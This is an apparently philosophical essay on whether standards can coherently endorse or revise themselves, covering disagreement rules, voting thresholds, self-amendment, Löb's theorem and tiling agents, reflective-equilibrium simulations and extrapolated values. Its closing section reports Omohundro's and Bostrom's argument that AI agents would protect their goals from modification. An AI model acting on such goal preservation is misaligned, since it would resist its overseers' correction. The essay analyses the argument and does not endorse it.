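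For example, suppose a person always moves halfway toward the opinion of an equally well-informed friend, while the friend thinks one should never move at all. She gives animal suffering a weight of 0.8, and the friend gives it 0.4. Under her rule, she should move to 0.6. But her rule also applies to their disagreement about rules, so she should move halfway toward the friend's rule. She should then move only a quarter of the way on animal suffering, to 0.7, so the same rule leads to two different weights.

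She could resolve the conflict by adopting the compromise rule. If c is the share of the distance she moves, and each new friend she meets thinks one should never move, then

next c = c − c × c

Her c starts at 0.5, drops to 0.25 and then 0.19, and is 0.07 after ten such friends. None of the friends has changed position. If her friends had all shared her rule, they would not have disputed it and she would have kept it. So whether her rule undermines itself depends on which rules her friends hold.

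Elga's solution is to exempt the rule from its own scope. The version he later published, *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), defends a partly conciliatory view that recommends giving ground on topics other than disagreement. One objection is that the exemption is arbitrary, since it removes exactly the topic that caused trouble. Elga draws on Lewis's magazines here. A magazine that recommends a rival does give advice nobody can follow consistently, but that doesn't entitle it to simply declare itself the best. Critics argue that it has to reach that verdict by the method it applies to every other product.

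Other replies deny that self-undermining is a defect. On one, someone can suspend judgment about whether the conciliatory view is correct and still give ground in all her other disagreements. On another, researchers may stay committed to a theory they no longer fully believe, because inquiry needs advocates. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that the problem affects many views about disagreement to some extent, rejects several proposed answers and defends one. Dixon (2024) restates the charge in *No hope for conciliationism*, and *More hope for conciliationism* lists it among many other objections, including that the view requires people to ignore evidence.

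For values, the reply about suspending judgment helps only if doubting a standard doesn't change how the agent acts. People can often keep a habit they doubt, but an agent that rewrites its standards whenever it doubts them would stop being open-minded after hearing from ten stubborn advisors.

### Voting rules that decide on voting rules

A group may use the same rule to make decisions and to change that rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe a voting rule by a threshold q, the number of votes needed to replace the status quo. A threshold q is *self-stable* if no other threshold is preferred to it by q or more voters. This is weaker than Lewis's condition, because a self-stable rule need not be anyone's favourite.

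Voters in the model judge a threshold by the decisions they expect it to produce. They choose the threshold before they know which proposal will come up, but each voter knows the probability that she will support it.

In a group of nine voters, five are cautious and four are eager. Each cautious voter has a 1 percent chance of supporting a proposal, and each eager voter has a 99 percent chance. A threshold of six votes gives a different result from a threshold of five only when exactly five people support the proposal. Those five would almost certainly be the four eager voters and one cautious voter. Each cautious voter would then have only about a one in five chance of being a supporter, so all five prefer the threshold of six, which would block the proposal. By the same reasoning they prefer seven to six, since only two of them would be among six supporters. But they prefer seven to eight,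 since three of them would be among seven supporters. The eager voters' favourite threshold is three.

| Current threshold | Who wants a different one | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | The five cautious voters want a higher one | Yes |
| 5 | The five cautious voters want 6 or 7 | Yes, with exactly five votes |
| 6 | The five cautious voters want 7, the four eager voters want a lower one | No, either change needs six votes |
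| 7 | The four eager voters want a lower one | No, they need seven votes |
| 8 or 9 | All nine want 7 | Yes |

Simple majority rule therefore allows its own replacement, and once the threshold is six, the four who preferred five cannot restore the old threshold. The change may outlast the majority that made it, because if one cautious voter later comes to prefer five, most of the group will want the old threshold but five votes will no longer be enough. The order of proposals also matters. If someone proposes six first, the group stays at six, because the five voters who adopted it would prefer seven but no longer have enough votes to change the threshold.

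If all voters have the same probability of supporting change and their number is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable threshold, even if everyone is very conservative. Each voter expects to be on the larger side however the votes divide, so each wants the larger side to win. Some other groups have several self-stable thresholds. Barberà and Jackson find that 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable for a group of five cautious and eleven eager voters, so the threshold such a group keeps may depend on the one it starts with.

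Some groups have no self-stable threshold at all. In one example with five voters, three support change with a probability of 1/2, one with 3/8 and one with 3/16. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. When the threshold is 2, the last two voters have enough votes to raise it to 3, and when it is 3, the first three have enough to lower it to 2. The group could alternate between the two thresholds forever without any voter changing her mind or making a mistake.

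A self-stable threshold always exists if there are only two types of voter, or if the group rules out thresholds below a simple majority. In the five-voter example, the second condition would exclude the threshold of 2 and make 3 self-stable.

Many constitutions instead use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. In this model, a constitution is a pair (q, Q), where ordinary decisions require q votes and changing q requires Q votes. It is self-stable if, for each alternative to q, fewer than Q voters prefer that alternative. Every group has at least one self-stable constitution, majority rule that only a unanimous vote can change, because there is always someone who doesn't want a higher threshold and someone who doesn't want a lower one. The median of the voters' favourite thresholds is also self-stable if changing it requires at least a majority. The nine voters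 would keep their threshold of five if changing it took six votes.

Majority rule combined with a two-thirds requirement for amendments is common, but it isn't always self-stable. In the group of sixteen, eleven voters want a threshold below the majority of nine, and they exceed the two thirds needed to change it. An amending threshold below the ordinary one is even more fragile. California used to require two thirds of the vote for certain school bond and tax measures, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 proposed lowering it to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, less than either the old requirement or the new one.

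A person can similarly demand more of an argument against her standards than of an argument against a particular value. If she demands enough, almost any standard will last. Knowing that her standard has survived many challenges is of limited use unless one also knows how strong a challenge would have been needed to change it. Self-stability is also defined relative to a given threshold Q. Barberà and Jackson mention that one could add a rule for changing Q, and then another for changing that rule.

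### Amendment clauses that authorise their own amendment

Legal theorists have asked whether a rule can authorise its own replacement. Suppose a constitution's only amending clause makes an amendment valid if and only if two thirds of the legislature approve it. Two thirds then approve a new clause that requires three quarters. The Danish jurist Alf Ross treated legal change as a deduction. Here the premises are the old clause and the two-thirds vote for the new one, and the conclusion is that amendments require three quarters. The conclusion contradicts the old clause, so Ross considered the deduction invalid.

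Peter Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agrees that self-amendment may well be self-contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. He reports that it has occurred in 47 of the 50 American states and that lawyers don't find it controversial. The usual reply to Ross is that the old clause loses its validity as the new one gains it, so the two are never in force together. Ross answers that this prevents two conflicting laws from being valid at once, but the deduction's conclusion is still inconsistent with its premise. His solution, according to the contents of Suber's book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, was an invisible amendment clause that nobody can change. Suber instead holds that a new clause is valid because people accept it.

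The contradiction does not arise in a dynamical model, because the new standard replaces the old one in the next round rather than being deduced from it. The model's fixed law resembles Ross's invisible clause, but the agent need not appeal to that law. The agent may simply come to accept the new standard, as in Suber's account. Suber also argues that a legal rule cannot make itself permanent by forbidding changes to itself. Similarly, if a person's standard includes the principle that she must never abandon it, that principle gives her a reason to keep the standard only while she accepts the principle.

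### Löb's theorem and the general proof of trust

An agent that acts only on proofs meets a more serious obstacle when it wants to endorse its own way of reasoning. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic and for statements about its own proofs, and write □P for the statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The implication □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for statements P that it already proves. If T proved it for 0 = 1, T would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So a consistent T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

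*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists four facts about T that are used to prove Löb's theorem. If T proves P, it also proves □P. T can combine proofs, so it proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). It also proves □P → □□P. Finally, T has sentences that refer to their own provability, and the proof uses one of these, a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P.

1. L implies □L → P. Since T can prove this and combine proofs, it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
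2. T also proves □L → □□L, and therefore □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T then also proves □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give P.

Now consider an agent that takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It could build a successor that searches for proofs faster but follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee what the successor will do, so it looks for a general argument:

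1. Suppose the successor takes some action b.
2. The successor acts only on proofs, so T proves that b is safe.
3. Therefore b is safe.

The third step needs the implication "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, which is the work that building a faster successor was supposed to spare it. The same obstacle arises if the successor is the agent itself after a change to its code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.

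The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be the weakest system that is still useful, and let each later system consist of the previous one plus the principle that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent with T₅ can then license a successor with T₄, which can license one with T₃, and so on. The fifth successor has T₀ and can't license another useful one in this way. Reflection would then weaken the standard of proof with each endorsement, without ever overturning it.

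Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property *tiles* if it repeats from each agent to its successor. They gave two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can prove that activating the next one is justified, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a level set in advance. This removes the limit on the number of successors, but no agent in these sequences gains a general proof that its own system is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests instead letting the successor think but not act. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

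Löb's theorem also affects agents that don't plan to build a successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referring sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the tiling problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than the agent that builds it and still be trustworthy. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research in this area as a search for agents that can reason about successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious.

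### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to obtain positive results for such agents. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones in this sense. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

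A standard example shows how a decision rule can undermine itself. A being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that does what is best given everything it knows will refuse to pay after heads, because paying would only lose it $10. But before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth $45 on average, so the agent would replace its own decision rule if it could.

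Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version chooses a single policy for every situation the agent might face. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that a policy's results depend only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy with self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it, and by assumption the two are equally good.

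They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has chosen everything in advance has no later decisions to trust. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, and cannot remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other choice being red, it will press red, although pressing green both times would earn more. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself.

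The second theorem therefore assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Under this assumption, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues criticise this too, because the agent's trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They then turn to a different assumption, roughly that the agent expects its later choice to do at least as well as any action it could impose now.

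*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 note, examines what happens if this last assumption holds only approximately. If the assumption is off by ε, a self-modification might still look better, but by no more than ε. Full tiling would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every later situation that a modification might affect. Demski has since moved on to agents that learn in the ordinary way. According to his MATS research page, *Abram Demski*, he now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one learning system and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

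Even where these theorems apply, they show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change its standard. It may be indifferent between its present standard and many others, in which case the standard is only neutrally stable.

### Self-endorsing standards that nothing leads to

A standard may endorse itself although no other standard, however similar, would lead an agent to it. Suppose the only arguments for trusting principles are themselves appeals to principle. A person whose trust in principles is s finds these arguments convincing only to the degree s, so of the trust she now has, she considers only the share s justified. Her standard then recommends

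R(s) = s²

Complete trust in principles and complete distrust are both self-endorsing, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. But if her trust is 0.99 and she keeps adopting what her standard recommends, it falls to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.72, 0.53, 0.28 and 0.08, and then below 0.01. With complete trust, she would approve of her standard every time she examined it, but the slightest doubt would eventually lead her to reject principles altogether, because any starting trust below 1 falls toward 0.

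Telling these cases apart requires looking at what neighbouring standards recommend. If they lead back to the original standard, the agent will return to it after a small disturbance. If each recommends itself, as every λ-method does after the repair to Lewis's measure, the agent stays wherever the disturbance leaves it.

A standard that other standards lead to is easier to predict as an endpoint, but not necessarily better. In Lewis's original result for an agent without evidence, λ = 0 endorses itself, and every other λ-method leads toward it. Yet a learner using λ = 0 is certain, after seeing a single white ball, that the next ball will be white. If cautious and bold learners all converged on this method, their agreement would not show that they had found the right one.

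## Human reflection and idealized values

Some philosophers hold that good values, or at least justified ones, are those a person would reach by reflecting well. On this view, nobody can check the endpoint of this reflection against an independent right answer, because the endpoint determines what is good.

### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

The best-developed account of such reflection is reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who wanted to explain what justifies logical and inductive inferences. Rawls later named the method. In his version, judgments can be as general as any principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is that judgments are the views a person actually holds, while principles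 are proposed representations of her outlook.

Critics complained that the method was too vague to assess. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded with a model that a computer can run. It starts from a finite list of sentences on a topic, their negations, and a fixed set of inferences among them. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts. They may conflict in ways the agent hasn't noticed, but it never accepts both a sentence and its negation. The agent's *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them.

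Three quantities measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments, *systematicity* how much it gets out of few principles, and *faithfulness* how far the agent has kept its initial commitments. The total score is

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

where the three weights are not negative and add up to 1. Each quantity has the form 1 − x², so a single small misfit costs little and further ones cost more. If N is the number of sentences, not counting negations, the x for each quantity is:

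- for account, the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication on which the agent has no view, divided by N
- for systematicity, the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content
- for faithfulness, the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or now denies, divided by N

The agent first holds its commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest Z. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie, the agent keeps its current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random.

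One of their examples has seven sentences, which we can read as two rival principles and five verdicts on cases. Principle A implies verdicts 1, 2 and 3 and rules out verdict 4. Principle B implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and rules out verdict 2. The agent begins by accepting all five verdicts and neither principle. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the formulas give these scores:

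| What the agent revises | Change | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Adopts B and verdict 1 as principles | 0.970 |
| Commitments | Accepts B, rejects A and verdict 2 | 0.987 |
| Theory | Drops verdict 1 as a principle | 0.991 |
| Commitments | Stops accepting verdict 1 | 0.992 |

After that, neither revision changes anything. The agent has replaced five unconnected verdicts with one principle and its consequences, losing two of the verdicts.

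In the first step, A with verdict 5 would have scored the same as B with verdict 1. If the random choice had gone the other way, the agent would have ended with A, accepting verdict 2 and rejecting verdict 4. So the same convictions and weights can lead to either of two opposed outlooks. A small difference at the start can break the tie. For example, an agent that initially rejects verdict 4 but accepts the other four always ends with A.

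### What the simulations found

Reflection in this model always stops. The agent changes its theory or set of commitments only if the change raises its score, Z, so it can never return to an earlier state, because every earlier state has a lower score. Since there are only finitely many possible states, the agent must eventually stop changing.

The process can come to rest below the highest possible score because it never revises theory and commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues simulated 500 random starting points in the seven-sentence example. In 95 percent of the runs, the resting point had the highest score available from that start. In 75 percent of those runs, the commitments also matched the theory's content exactly, which they call a full reflective equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

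Where the agent stops can depend on the weights. In the last step of the table, giving up verdict 1 improves account by 1/49. But this is the agent's second departure from its initial commitments, and because departures are squared, it lowers faithfulness by 3/49, three times as much as the first. The agent therefore takes this step only if α_A is greater than 3 × α_F. With the weights above, α_A is 0.35 and 3 × α_F is 0.30, so the agent takes it. If we raise the weight of faithfulness to 0.12 and lower that of systematicity to 0.53, 3 × α_F becomes 0.36, and the agent keeps a verdict that its theory doesn't explain. Beisbart and colleagues report that their weights lie inside a larger region with the same results, but in this run they are close to its edge.

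Suppose the agent with the changed weights takes up the topic again a year later and counts its present commitments as its initial ones. Giving up verdict 1 is now its first departure and lowers faithfulness by only 1/49, so the comparison is 0.35 against 0.12, and the agent gives it up. Faithfulness acts like the anchor in the linear model, and the agent has moved that anchor. Its earlier position was stable only as long as it measured faithfulness from its original commitments.

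Later simulations of the same model tested whether different agents converge. They covered 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences, with two agents starting from random points in each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to only one. In 2,444 topics, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, but the two agents reached the same one in only 648 of those topics (27 percent).

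Still, reflection brought the agents closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. The pressure toward systematic theories probably explains much of this, since few theories derive a lot from few principles. For 30 topics, the simulations also covered every possible starting point. In a typical topic, about 870 of the 2,186 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different ones. But for every sentence in every topic, some of these equilibria accepted it and others accepted its negation, so reflection didn't settle any question for everybody.

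These agents reflected alone, and contact with others might bring them closer together or drive them apart. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model to study communities. Their model guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium, and it places numerous constraints on how agents deliberate. Baumgaertner and Lassiter still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

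### When the weights are open to revision

In the model, the agent revises its principles and verdicts but not its weights, which the modeller chooses. Beisbart and colleagues discuss several ways to set the weights. Particular weights could be part of what reflective equilibrium means, they could depend on the topic, or each person could choose her own. They note that letting each person choose would cover more of what people actually do, but the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary. They also point out that there is no general answer to the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because how conservative it is depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. The modeller also chooses the form of the model. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compare the model with three variants and conclude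 that which one to use depends on the context.

For someone who reflects on her standards, the weights are themselves a topic. Suppose the person in the running example has two positions open to her. Position P is a patchwork of principles that fits her verdicts about people and animals and stays close to where she began. It scores 0.9 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.8 for faithfulness. Position Q derives nearly everything from the principle that equal suffering counts equally. It scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. Which one is better depends on her weights:

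| | Cautious weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | Systematic weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Q | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Suppose each position also includes a view about which weights to use. If P includes the view that the cautious weights are better, and Q that the systematic ones are, there are two self-endorsing endpoints. Someone who starts with P and the cautious weights will find P better whenever she checks. Likewise, someone who starts with Q and the systematic weights will keep finding Q better.

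With other combinations, the order of revision matters. Suppose she holds P but starts with the systematic weights. If she reconsiders her position first, she moves to Q and stays there. If she reconsiders her weights first, she adopts the cautious weights because she holds P, and she stays with P because it ranks first under those weights.

The outcome is different if each position recommends the weights that favour its rival. Someone who holds P might come to think that a patchwork so close to her upbringing shows how little she has valued system. After moving to Q, she might be struck by how much she has given up, and decide that faithfulness deserves more weight. Her score then goes through the following values:

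1. She holds P under the cautious weights, with a score of 0.76.
2. She adopts the systematic weights, and P's score drops to 0.54.
3. She moves to Q, with a score of 0.80.
4. She adopts the cautious weights, and Q's score drops to 0.58.
5. She moves to P, with a score of 0.76, and the cycle begins again.

Each change of position is an improvement by the weights she has at the time, but every change of weights here lowers the score. The proof that reflection must stop therefore no longer applies, because it requires a single, unchanging Z that never falls.

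Smaller steps don't stop her from switching between P and Q. P beats Q when the cautious weights make up more than about 59 percent of her mixture of the two sets. Suppose that in each round she moves her mixture a tenth of the way toward the weights that her current position recommends, and then picks the better position. Her mixture soon stays within about 6 percentage points of that threshold, so her standards hardly change any more, but she keeps switching positions forever.

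One could restore the proof by letting her change the weights only when this raises the score of the view she already holds, but then she would not need to reflect at all. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, if she puts all the weight on faithfulness, her initial commitments get the maximum score of 1, whatever they are. A rule for revising weights has to keep her from choosing them just because they raise her own score, so it would have to be based on something other than the score.

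### "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) deliberately makes the rules of reflection revisable. It proposes that a powerful AI first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wanted the box with the diamond, so in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, he wants box B.

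Correcting Fred's belief about the box is easy, but most of the proposal requires deciding which changes to a person count as improvements. Yudkowsky includes two clauses for this. The first is that the wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which he explains as counting only the desires a person would want counted. If Fred has a repressed wish to murder Steve that would horrify him on reflection, the extrapolation should leave it out. The second, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

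These clauses move the choice of a starting rule but do not remove it, because the AI still needs some procedure for extrapolating how people would wish the extrapolation done. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that the programmers have to supply a definition of volition good enough to find a better one. He adds that acceptable starting definitions might all lead to essentially the same endpoint, or might fall into different "self-consistent attractors".

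The clauses exclude any procedure that people would replace if they used it to choose among procedures. If P and Q each recommend their own weights, both pass this test, and the starting weights determine which one the AI finds. If each recommends the other's weights, neither passes, and the extrapolation has no stable result. For the first case, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might survey all the starting procedures and their endpoints to see whether one stands out. But that judgment also requires weights, and P stands out under the cautious weights while Q stands out under the systematic ones. If several endpoints remain, each best by its own criterion, he accepts any of them that is a good place to live.

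For the second case, he uses the term *muddle*. A person is muddled if she wouldn't want a banana once she had one, but would complain if she didn't get one. Someone cycling between P and Q is similarly muddled, since each position makes the other look better. He also describes *spread*, the unpredictability of a person's future wishes. When muddle and spread grow too large, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

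The revisable procedure tolerates error. If the programmers had to write down the right values themselves, any mistake would be permanent. A starting procedure, however, can be flawed and still lead to a good endpoint, as long as it lies in that endpoint's basin. Yudkowsky says the programmers must try their best to be perfect but need not succeed. How much this tolerance helps depends on how large the basins are, which nobody has measured for human values. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge.

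Some starting choices are also hard to undo. Yudkowsky rejects having the AI extrapolate each individual separately and let everyone have their own wish, because no individual volition could then rewrite the rules for how individuals interact. A collective procedure could later decide in favour of an individual one, but not the other way round. He found a similar fault in his own draft, which required broad agreement for large changes, much as a high amending threshold does for voters. Two days after writing it, he objected that a rule of compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it.

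The same is true of the choice of whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would start with all humans now alive and let them decide, on reflection, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Someone who gives animal suffering full weight might object that the animals should have been included from the start. The procedure would correct the omission only if humans, judging by human standards, came to see it as a mistake.

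### Whether idealized values have authority

Idealizing subjectivism is the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. Joe Carlsmith, who had long regarded it as his best guess about ethics, explains in *On the limits of idealized values* why it troubles him. He groups the problems under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Circularity arises when we ask which idealization counts. If the idealized self chooses, we need that self before we can say what idealizing is. If the person chooses now, her unexamined opinions about reflection control everything that follows. Indeterminacy arises when several reasonable idealizations lead to different values. It can also arise under a single procedure, as it did with the random choice between principles A and B. Passivity arises when a person treats her true values as a fact about a hypothetical self.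 She can then only try to find out what that self would say, even where there is nothing to find until she decides.

Carlsmith concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, idealized values can't provide the privileged standard that some people hope for. He still thinks people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical selves. But they can't forever try to approximate the person they would become, and at some point they have to make themselves into someone.

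Another objection is that if a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, it's unclear why the attitudes of a better-informed version of her should count for more than her own. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to check. Critics suspect that subjectivists idealize to get answers that other people would accept.

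The example of Fred's boxes suggests a reply. Fred asked for box A because of a false belief, and he would drop the request himself if he learned the truth, so correcting the belief serves an aim he already has. This reply works well for facts but less well for standards, because a person who moves from the cautious to the systematic weights need not have been wrong about any fact. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides of this debate have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

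Defenders can also accept some indeterminacy and claim authority only for the conclusions it doesn't affect. Suppose a third position scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. P and Q both beat it on all three counts, so no choice of weights could make it the best. Beisbart and colleagues prove more generally that if several sets of weights give the same best states, so does every mixture of them, which means one only has to check the extremes. A person might therefore learn from idealized reflection that certain views are untenable, even if it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones she should hold.

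### Which self may approve the change

Suppose she moves from P and the cautious weights to Q and the systematic ones. The change is a loss by her earlier standard, from 0.76 to 0.58, and a gain by her later one, from 0.54 to 0.80. Whether it was good depends on which standard we should use to judge it.

If her earlier self decides, she should never have moved. The same rule would have kept someone who began with Q from moving to P, so it preserves whatever standard a person starts with. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He points out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Even many opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

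One can try to soften the earlier self's veto by arguing that legitimate changes serve a deeper value that stays the same. For example, a man who learns to love poetry may have been seeking pleasure all along and found a new source of it. This explanation is informative only if one specifies in advance which changes the deeper value would forbid, since one can postulate such a value behind any change.

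If the later self decides whether a change in values is legitimate, the move from P to Q is legitimate, but so is the move back, because P ranks higher under the cautious weights that come with it. Successful brainwashing would also pass, because its victims approve of the result. Requiring that the later values were already present in an undeveloped form doesn't help, because the same early values can develop in different directions. A child who finds all violence atrocious may grow up to be a pacifist, or to support a strong state that keeps everyone else from using force. Either adult can truthfully claim to have developed what the child cared about.

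Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* suggests that the earlier standard often gives no clear answer. A person with two moral rules may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, and may not know what counts as lying in a hard case. A simpler and broader value can settle such questions. A commenter objected that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to start caring about a W that happens to summarise them. It could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that discovering W may change the old values. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their environments, and evolutionary theory changed that idea instead of merely summarising it.

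Ngo's reply is strongest where the earlier standard doesn't address the case. It doesn't cover another of his examples, in which someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and starts to lie whenever it's useful. Her earlier standard clearly ruled out useful lies, but the broader value overrode it.

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for a kind of change in values that neither a person's earlier self nor her later self can approve alone. Someone who takes a course in order to appreciate fine cooking doesn't yet enjoy it as an expert would, so she can't fully justify the effort by her present tastes. But she partly and indirectly grasps what is good about it, and works toward a fuller understanding. Her earlier self sets the direction and admits that her present view is incomplete, and her later self, if all goes well, can say what the effort was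 for. This fits a person who suspects that she has undervalued animals and sets out to learn more about them. It fits less well with experiences such as becoming a parent, which can change people's values in ways they could hardly anticipate.

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI systems that might alter people's values, argues that a change in values is legitimate to the extent that the person could determine its course herself. This separates the aspirant from the victim of brainwashing even if they end up with the same values. But people also revise their ideas of what it means to determine one's own course. Someone who joins a strict religious order may come to see her former independence as slavery to her impulses, and to believe that giving it up made her free.

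In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide somewhat as a group does, by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If we apply this to P and Q, and assume the two selves' scores share a common scale, the result depends on how much weight we give the earlier self.

| Weight of the earlier self | From P to Q | From Q to P | Outcome |
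|---|---|---|---|
| Above 59 percent | Rejected | Rejected | She stays where she started |
| Between 41 and 59 percent | Approved | Rejected | She ends at Q from either start |
| Below 41 percent | Approved | Approved | She can go back and forth forever |

With equal weights, P scores 0.65 and Q scores 0.69. In this example, a compromise between the selves makes reflection converge, but only if neither self counts for much more than the other. P is better than Q by 0.18 by her earlier standard, and Q is better than P by 0.26 by her later standard. P therefore scores higher overall only if her earlier self gets more than 59 percent of the weight, so a person who holds P has a reason to give her earlier self more than that, and a person who holds Q has a reason not to.

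## Agents that judge changes by their present goals

If a person's present self always decides alone, the dispute between her earlier and later selves ends quickly. She accepts a change of values only if it looks good by her current values. Many writers on AI expect advanced agents to decide this way, because an agent can usually get more of what it wants if it keeps wanting it.

### The argument and its exceptions

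Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made this argument about self-improving AI systems. He expects them to clarify their goals and write them down as a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a program that plays both chess and checkers and needs to weigh one game against the other. Once a system has a utility function, it can rate the results of changing that function. A program that cares about chess would win fewer chess games if it cared only about checkers, so it rates this change as a loss. Omohundro concludes that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though he discusses some that will want to modify theirs.

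He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a psychological pull. Filing taxes spares people trouble whatever they want from life, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. The argument covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Someone whose final goal is to reduce animal suffering may give up eggs, then start eating them again after learning more about farming, without changing that goal. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little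 when one copy ends, as long as the others pursue the same goals.

He also lists situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose. If others can inspect its goals, it may benefit from making it a final goal to keep its commitments, because partners will then accept deals they would otherwise refuse. It may also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, if part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, it may delete that part to save space.

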